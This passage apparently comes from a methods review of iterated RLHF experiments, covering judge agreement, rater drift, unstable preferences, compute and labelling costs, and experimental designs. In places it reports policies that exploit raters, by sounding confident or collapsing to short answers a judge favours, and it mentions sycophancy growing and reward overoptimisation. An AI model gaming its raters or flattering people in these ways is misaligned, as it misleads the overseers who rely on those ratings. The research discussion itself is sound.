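A judge also tends to become less useful as the policy improves. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their labellers on about 57% of pairs from supervised models but only about 50%, no better than chance, of pairs from a model trained on human feedback. Their reward models agreed with labellers on 62% of pairs from the model trained on human feedback, and using them as judges would reduce the number of human ratings needed by about 6%. A correction measured at generation 1 therefore cannot be reused at generation 5, and each arm and generation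 needs its own random sample of human ratings. With that sample, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is related to the training labels, though the judge may do little to reduce the number of ratings needed.

### When the raters change

All these calculations treat human judgment as fixed, but people's standards may change over the months it takes to train several generations. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested this with 63 researchers at Duke University. In two waves, typically about three weeks apart, each researcher rated on a scale from 0 to 10 six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea from a recent paper in their field. The human-written idea was the same in both waves, and nobody told the participants that it would return.

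Between the waves, Zhang and colleagues fitted a language-model evaluator to the first ratings and used it to select the six most promising ideas for each person from the same pool of 100. Ratings of AI ideas rose by 0.29 points, but ratings of the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points, so the increase for AI ideas is not by itself evidence that the fitting helped.

If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the average ratings of the AI ideas in each wave, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ those of the control idea, the corrected change is

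$$(A_2-A_1)-(C_2-C_1)\approx-0.16$$

No gain remained after the correction. On average, nearly half of the AI ideas had appeared in both waves, which would hide some of the evaluator's effect. Among ideas that appeared in only one wave, the correction reduced the gain from 0.57 to 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

The study supports using a control item more strongly than it supports a general drift in standards. The rise of 0.44 was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. The interval for the corrected change runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real gain as large as the original 0.29 is still possible. The correction was very noisy because each person rated only one control idea. One person's rating of the same idea would have to change by about 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could confidently call it a change of opinion. Four control ideas per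 person would halve the error in the estimated drift if the rating errors were independent, but would lengthen a survey that already took 20 to 30 minutes.

The correction assumes that drift affects the control and the other items equally. This assumption might not hold here, because the control was the only item certain to be familiar in the second wave, and it was a human idea that scored well above the AI ideas. Better controls for a feedback pipeline would be saved first-generation responses of varying quality, placed at random among the new ones.

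Stiennon and colleagues had used a similar control five years earlier. Most of their batches included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones, and the rate at which labellers preferred one to the other stayed the same within noise. Regular feedback and shared instructions may have kept the labellers' standards steady.

Researchers who save every generation's outputs can avoid most of the problem of raters' standards changing over time by having people rate all the outputs at the end, in random order. If people instead rate each generation when it is produced, the generation number is confounded with the rating date. Control items are most useful when rating has to begin before the last generation exists. Direct comparisons between two responses cancel a general rise in raters' generosity, since it benefits both responses, but they don't cancel a change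 in taste, such as a growing dislike of long answers.

### Whether ratings express preferences at all

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection, arguing that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If so, human evaluation may be measuring opinions that people did not hold before they were asked.

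Ghafouri and colleagues draw part of their evidence from PRISM, a public dataset in which some people rated an identical exchange more than once. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The team examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 57% as answers without any real opinion and 32% as opinions formed on the spot. Because these cases were all selected for inconsistency, the shares do not show how common such answers are overall.

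PluriHarms asked people to rate how harmful prompts are and compared their ratings of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, but this figure comes from only three pairs of prompts. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

A common reply is that such errors average out. In a blind comparison with random order, people without an opinion add noise to both arms equally. If half of all choices are random, and people with a real preference favour the new model 60% of the time, the new model will win 55% of comparisons. Detecting the difference then takes about 780 ratings instead of 190, but the noise does not change which model comes out ahead.

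Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the errors are not symmetrical. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters judged prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this effect may come from the scale, since a person who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce better reward models. But the result shows that absolute claims, such as the share of responses that people consider harmful, depend on which raters remain in the sample.

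Human ratings are partly defensible because people's criteria are stable. Individual scores in the Duke study varied considerably, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity. This is a reason to compare models with one another within a single wave rather than rely on a score from one occasion.

Averaging does not help when a policy has learned to exploit the raters' inconsistency. If confident wording sways people, and training has made one arm more confident, that arm will win a fair, blind comparison for a reason the same people might reject on reflection. Repeating some comparisons and rewording others can show how much of the result is unstable. For example, if people reverse their choice on 20% of repeated pairs, up to 40% of all choices may be random, because a random choice between two options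 matches the previous one half the time.

Repetition cannot reveal when people consistently interpret a word such as "helpful" differently. One person may take it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Asking about specific qualities makes such differences easier to see. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers score summaries separately for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The models trained on human feedback did better on all four, but they improved most on coverage, so people had probably rewarded summaries in large part for including more information from the post.

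## How cost limits generations, model size and repeats

Human ratings are only one of the costs of a feedback experiment. In every round, researchers also pay to generate responses, label them and train on the labels, and they pay again for each arm and each seed. If all rounds cost about the same, the total is

$$C = A\times G\times S\times\big(c_{\text{generate}}+c_{\text{label}}+c_{\text{train}}+c_{\text{evaluate}}\big)$$

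where $A$ is the number of arms, $G$ the number of generations, $S$ the number of seeds, and each $c$ a cost per round. Because these numbers multiply, an experiment with twice as many arms, generations and seeds costs eight times as much. Most researchers therefore economise on at least one of them, or on the size of the model.

### What a round costs

Using 2023 prices, Lee and colleagues estimated that a model label cost about 6 US cents and a human label about 67. For each model label, GPT-4 reads 830 tokens and writes 61 tokens of reasoning, at 3 and 6 cents per thousand, then repeats the process with the responses in the opposite order. For each human label, they assumed that a labeller reads 304 words and that Google Cloud's annotation service charges about 11 cents per 50 words. Neither estimate includes training annotators, hiring experts or setting up the model. The elevenfold gap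 is only a rough guide because model prices change quickly. It also depends on how much the judge writes. At the same prices, a judge that wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning each time would cost 29 cents per label.

Wolf and colleagues report unusually complete computing figures in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Four rounds with their 410-million-parameter policy took about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor (GPU) for each seed and configuration. Scoring the test responses with the gold reward model took about another 18 hours, a third of the total. At an assumed 2 dollars per GPU-hour, each round cost about 27 dollars, including scoring. The gold model also supplied the 1,000 labels for each round, which at Lee's prices would have cost 60 dollars from GPT-4 or 670 dollars from people.

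Human labels would therefore have cost about 25 times as much as the computing. With large models, the computing costs more than the labels. If training time grew in proportion to model size, one round with a 70-billion-parameter policy would take about 1,500 GPU-hours, or 3,000 dollars. The 780 human comparisons needed to detect a 55% win rate would cost about 520 dollars at Lee's price, less than one round of human training labels. Cost is therefore a weak reason to leave people out of the final evaluation of short texts.

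### Crossing the factors or changing one at a time

Wolf and colleagues compared three options for each of three factors (preference data, reward models and starting policy), which gives 27 arms. Running every arm for four rounds with eight seeds would take $27\times4\times8=864$ rounds. Changing one factor at a time from a baseline needs seven arms (the baseline and two alternatives for each factor), or $7\times4\times8=224$ rounds. At 53 GPU-hours for each four-round run, the full design would take about 11,400 GPU-hours and the smaller one about 3,000. Wolf and colleagues used a plan close to the smaller one.

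The smaller plan omits 20 of the 27 combinations and can't estimate any interaction between the factors. For example, it can't show whether combining reward models still helps once the preference data is pooled. Wolf and colleagues note that both methods carry information forward from earlier rounds, so their benefits may overlap. The plan also can't show whether the best way to combine reward models depends on where the policy starts, whether pooling data makes it safer to continue from the previous policy, or whether any of these effects depends on the third factor.

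Running all 27 arms can be a better use of a budget than changing one factor at a time. With two seeds per arm, it would take 216 rounds, slightly fewer than the 224 needed to change one factor at a time. Nine arms share each option, so an average for that option would come from 18 runs instead of eight, and the standard error of a difference between two options would fall by a third. Estimates of interactions would still be imprecise, though researchers could detect large interactions. The main drawback is that these averages cover every setting of the other factors, including bad ones. If continued policies collapse with every reward model, those runs provide little evidence about which reward model is best.

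### Branching from shared checkpoints

Suppose researchers want to know in which of four generations a switch from human to AI labels does the most damage. They need one chain with human labels throughout and four others that each switch in a single generation. Run separately, these five chains take 20 rounds. But the chain that switches in generation 4 matches the all-human chain through generation 3, so it can start from the model saved at that point.

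| Generation with AI labels | Rounds as a separate run | New rounds when branched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 14 |

For $G$ generations, the totals are $G(G+1)$ and $G(G+3)/2$, so the saving approaches half as chains get longer. Branching saves even more when researchers want every combination. Over four generations, the 16 possible sequences of human and AI labels take 64 rounds as separate runs, but only $2+4+8+16=30$ as a branching tree. The tree lets researchers estimate every interaction between generations. Each checkpoint has to save whatever the next round inherits, which may include the reward model and earlier data as well as the policy.

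Branched arms share the random variation from their early rounds, so comparing them is more precise. But the result may hold only for that one history, so researchers still have to repeat whole chains from the beginning. If the true effect of a switch varies between chains with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each comparison adds random error with a standard deviation of 4 points, eight comparisons branched from one chain estimate the average effect with a standard error of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2/8}\approx3.3$ points. One comparison in each of eight chains gives $\sqrt{(3^2+4^2)/8}\approx1.8$. Roe and colleagues ran into this problem when growth in sycophancy recurred only in repeats that kept the same first model. Repeating the branched design eight times takes 112 rounds, compared with 160 if each arm runs separately from the start.

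### Two tests on very small models

Another way to save money is to use a smaller model. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, studied whether models grow apart politically when each learns from a different audience. They took questions from Pew Research Center surveys and knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered them. A model wrote eight candidate answers to each question, and simulated users preferred the candidate most popular in their own party. The researchers then trained two copies of the model with DPO, one on feedback from a 90% Democratic audience and the other on feedback from a 90% Republican one. They counted how often the copies chose different answers to unseen questions on which the parties disagree.

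Törnberg and colleagues tested the amount of feedback and the mixing of audiences on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, because its small size made it practical to run many conditions. As the number of simulated users per question rose from 10 to 20 to 50, the copies of the model disagreed on 20.6%, 26.9% and 32.9% of questions. They call this accumulation, but it refers to more feedback within one round of training, not more rounds. In the mixing test, they replaced a growing share of each copy's feedback with feedback from the general population.

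| Share of feedback pooled | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the copies disagreed | 31.9% | 21.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 3.8% |

Each condition ran only once, but the order of the results is still some evidence. If pooling had no effect, five independent results would fall in this order one time in 120. The three accumulation results are much weaker evidence, because they would rise in order one time in six by chance. Under full pooling, both copies learn from the same population, so the difference between them is a rough estimate of how much two copies differ by chance. The test supports the claim that pooling reduces disagreement in this model, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in another.

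Törnberg and colleagues simulated repeated cycles in which models attract users and learn from them, but no language model in the study went through these cycles. In the simulation, 5,000 artificial users choose among four models. Each model is a position on a political scale, and a formula moves it towards the average opinion of its users. Many rounds take almost no compute because the formula replaces retraining. However, the formula assumes that models keep responding to feedback in the same way, and only repeated training could test this.

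Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, ran an even cheaper test to try to make a 0.6-billion-parameter model write less formulaic Chinese essays. The model wrote several responses to each prompt, and a judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, compared pairs of them in both orders. Qian used 89 pairs on which the two judgments agreed to train a first version with DPO, which took 4.5 minutes of GPU time. The judge then compared this version with the base model on 24 pairs of responses to eight unseen prompts. The new version won 18, lost two and tied four.

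All five versions of Qian's model started from the same base model and trained on responses that the base model had written. Qian calls them iterations, but they are not generations, because no version learned from another's output. The second version used 240 pairs and more training steps, and its median response shrank to 75 characters, although the prompts asked for about 300. The judge had preferred the shorter response in 68% of the agreed pairs. Adding a loss term that made the model imitate the preferred responses restored part of the length.

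This is useful evidence that a judge's modest preference can become an extreme tendency in the policy within minutes of training, and a good reason to check for the same failure before a more expensive run. The win rate is less informative because the same judge supplied both the labels and the evaluation, and no people compared the trained models. The 24 comparisons are also not independent, because they use only eight prompts. Computing time doesn't explain the lack of repeated training runs, since 20 seeds of the first version would have taken 90 minutes.

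### Many rounds with larger models

Developers with real users can afford to train larger models over more generations, but they usually change several things in each round. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a chat model that Meta built from Llama 3.1 for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each round, Meta collected new conversations, trained new reward models from Llama 3.1 70B, and trained the next chat model with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Trained annotators supplied the main preference signal, so this is not a pure AI-feedback loop.

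Meta tested the last eight versions for seven days each on randomly chosen groups of users. Seven of them increased both the breadth of engagement, by up to 8.8%, and its depth, by up to 19.4%. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that those versions raised engagement. The tests do not show which part of the cycle was responsible, because the data, the reward models and the questions to annotators all changed across versions. Engagement is also the quantity Meta was trying to increase, and people may spend more time with a model without finding its answers better.

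*CharacterFlywheel* follows one lineage, as does *CARE* (2026), which reports five iterations of a 31-billion-parameter customer-service model. Each iteration trained on a new set of data meant to correct the model's mistakes. The developers scored every version on the same 559 cases and divided live traffic between their model and GPT-5.4, which had previously handled that traffic. Both models served customers in the same period, so any change in the customers or the service affected both. This controls for such changes better than comparing one month's ratings with the next, but it still measures only the effect of a whole iteration.

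Researchers have also run ablations, which vary one part of the pipeline, on models larger than Wolf's. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three iterations and GPT-4o as the labeller. When the researchers varied the number of responses per prompt from one to seven, the length-controlled win rate stayed within 2.1 points. But the number of training pairs also rose from 6,733 to 68,819, which increased the number of updates. The researchers acknowledge that such a test does not isolate one factor. An extra arm with seven responses per prompt and only 6,733 pairs would have isolated the effect of the number of responses at little cost.

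In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the gold-model design at NVIDIA to policies of 8 and 70 billion parameters. A 340-billion-parameter reward model labelled the responses and scored the results. In one test with three runs per arm, they compared training on real users' prompts with training on synthetic ones. The gold scores clearly separated the two arms, but MT-Bench, a popular benchmark judged by a model, was too noisy to do so. A precise measure can therefore reduce the number of runs needed, although the gold score is precise partly because it measures exactly what the labels rewarded.

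The table compares these studies with some of the earlier ones. Repeats are separate training runs of the same arm.

| Study | Model trained | Generations | Repeats | Source of truth | Human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 XS | 1 | 1 | Human raters | About 2,000 sets of responses, three raters each |
| Wolf and colleagues | 410M | 4 | 8 (4 in one arm) | 7B gold reward model | None |
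| Wang, Wang and colleagues | 8B | 2 to 4 | 1 | GPT-4o as judge | None |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | 4B | 15 | 5 | Known answers | None |
| Vo and colleagues | 7B | 10 | 3 | Mentions of owls | One person checked 340 answers |
| Törnberg and colleagues, small test | 0.5B | 1 | 1 | Survey answers | None |
| Törnberg and colleagues, main test | 1.5B to 20B | 1 | 5 | Survey answers | None |
| Qian | 0.6B | 1 | 1 | AI judge | None of the DPO models |
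| Nie and colleagues | Llama 3.1 | 15 | 1 | User engagement | Annotators and live users |
| *CARE* | 31B | 5 | 1 | 559 fixed cases | Ratings from live users |

None of these studies combines several generations, repeated chains and a human comparison of the final policies. Larger models may also get fewer rounds within a single study. Yi and colleagues ran 60 rounds of regression, 40 of a small image generator and 15 of a 135-million-parameter language model.

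### Whether small, short experiments predict large, long ones

The best evidence for using small policies comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that policy size did not change the shape of their overoptimisation curves. Wolf and colleagues cite this result to justify their 410-million-parameter policy. But that policy is a third the size of the smaller one Gao tested, and Gao's experiments had only one round. Over several rounds, the policy also writes the responses that train the next reward model, so its size could matter even if it has no effect in a single round.

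In Wolf's experiments, combining reward models clearly helped only with the larger, 160-million-parameter ones, so findings at one size may not hold at another. This does not contradict Gao's finding, because Gao varied the size of the policy while Wolf varied the size of the reward model. It does suggest that researchers who need to cut costs should shrink the policy before the reward model. Even Wolf's larger reward models were tiny by commercial standards, so the ranking of methods might change again at larger sizes.

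The best number of training rounds can also depend on model size. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) trained Qwen models of 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters to use software tools by contrasting an expert's actions with the model's own likely mistakes. Each round used new mistakes from the latest model. The 9-billion-parameter model performed best after one round, while the smaller models gained from more. Choosing the number of rounds from the 2-billion-parameter results would therefore have wasted computing on the largest model.

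Differences between model families make extrapolation even harder. In Törnberg's main experiments, paired copies disagreed on 41% of questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 12% with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 21% with OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. Disagreement did not rise or fall steadily with size, and because each size came from a different family, the effects of size and family can't be separated. The direction of the difference was more consistent, with the model trained on mostly Democratic feedback giving the more Democratic answers on average in all five runs for every family.

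Running too few rounds can be as misleading as using small models. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) reports gains over five generations, averaged across three runs, when each model trained on correct plans from earlier models. Those results can't show whether a decline would begin in the sixth generation. In *POET* (2025), which used DPO to train models that rewrite prompts for image generators, every measure improved for six rounds. Image quality then fell, although the match between images and prompts kept improving. The first six rounds had used the whole dataset once, so later rounds repeated data. An additional arm with fresh prompts from round seven would show whether repeated feedback or repeated data caused the decline.

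Extrapolation is safer when researchers understand the mechanism and the mechanism stays the same. If a fixed verifier pulls a model towards the verifier's centre by the same fraction each round, researchers can estimate where the model will end up from a few rounds. But they could not have predicted the effect of running out of new data from the first six rounds of *POET*.

A reasonable compromise is to run the full design on a small model and repeat only the decisive comparison on a large one. Two arms, four generations and three seeds take 24 rounds. At the rough estimate of 3,000 dollars per round for a 70-billion-parameter policy, that would cost about 72,000 dollars, compared with 670,000 for the 224-round plan. If the difference between the arms is similar at both sizes, the other small-model results become more credible. If it disappears or reverses, the effect depends on model size,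 which more small runs could not have shown.
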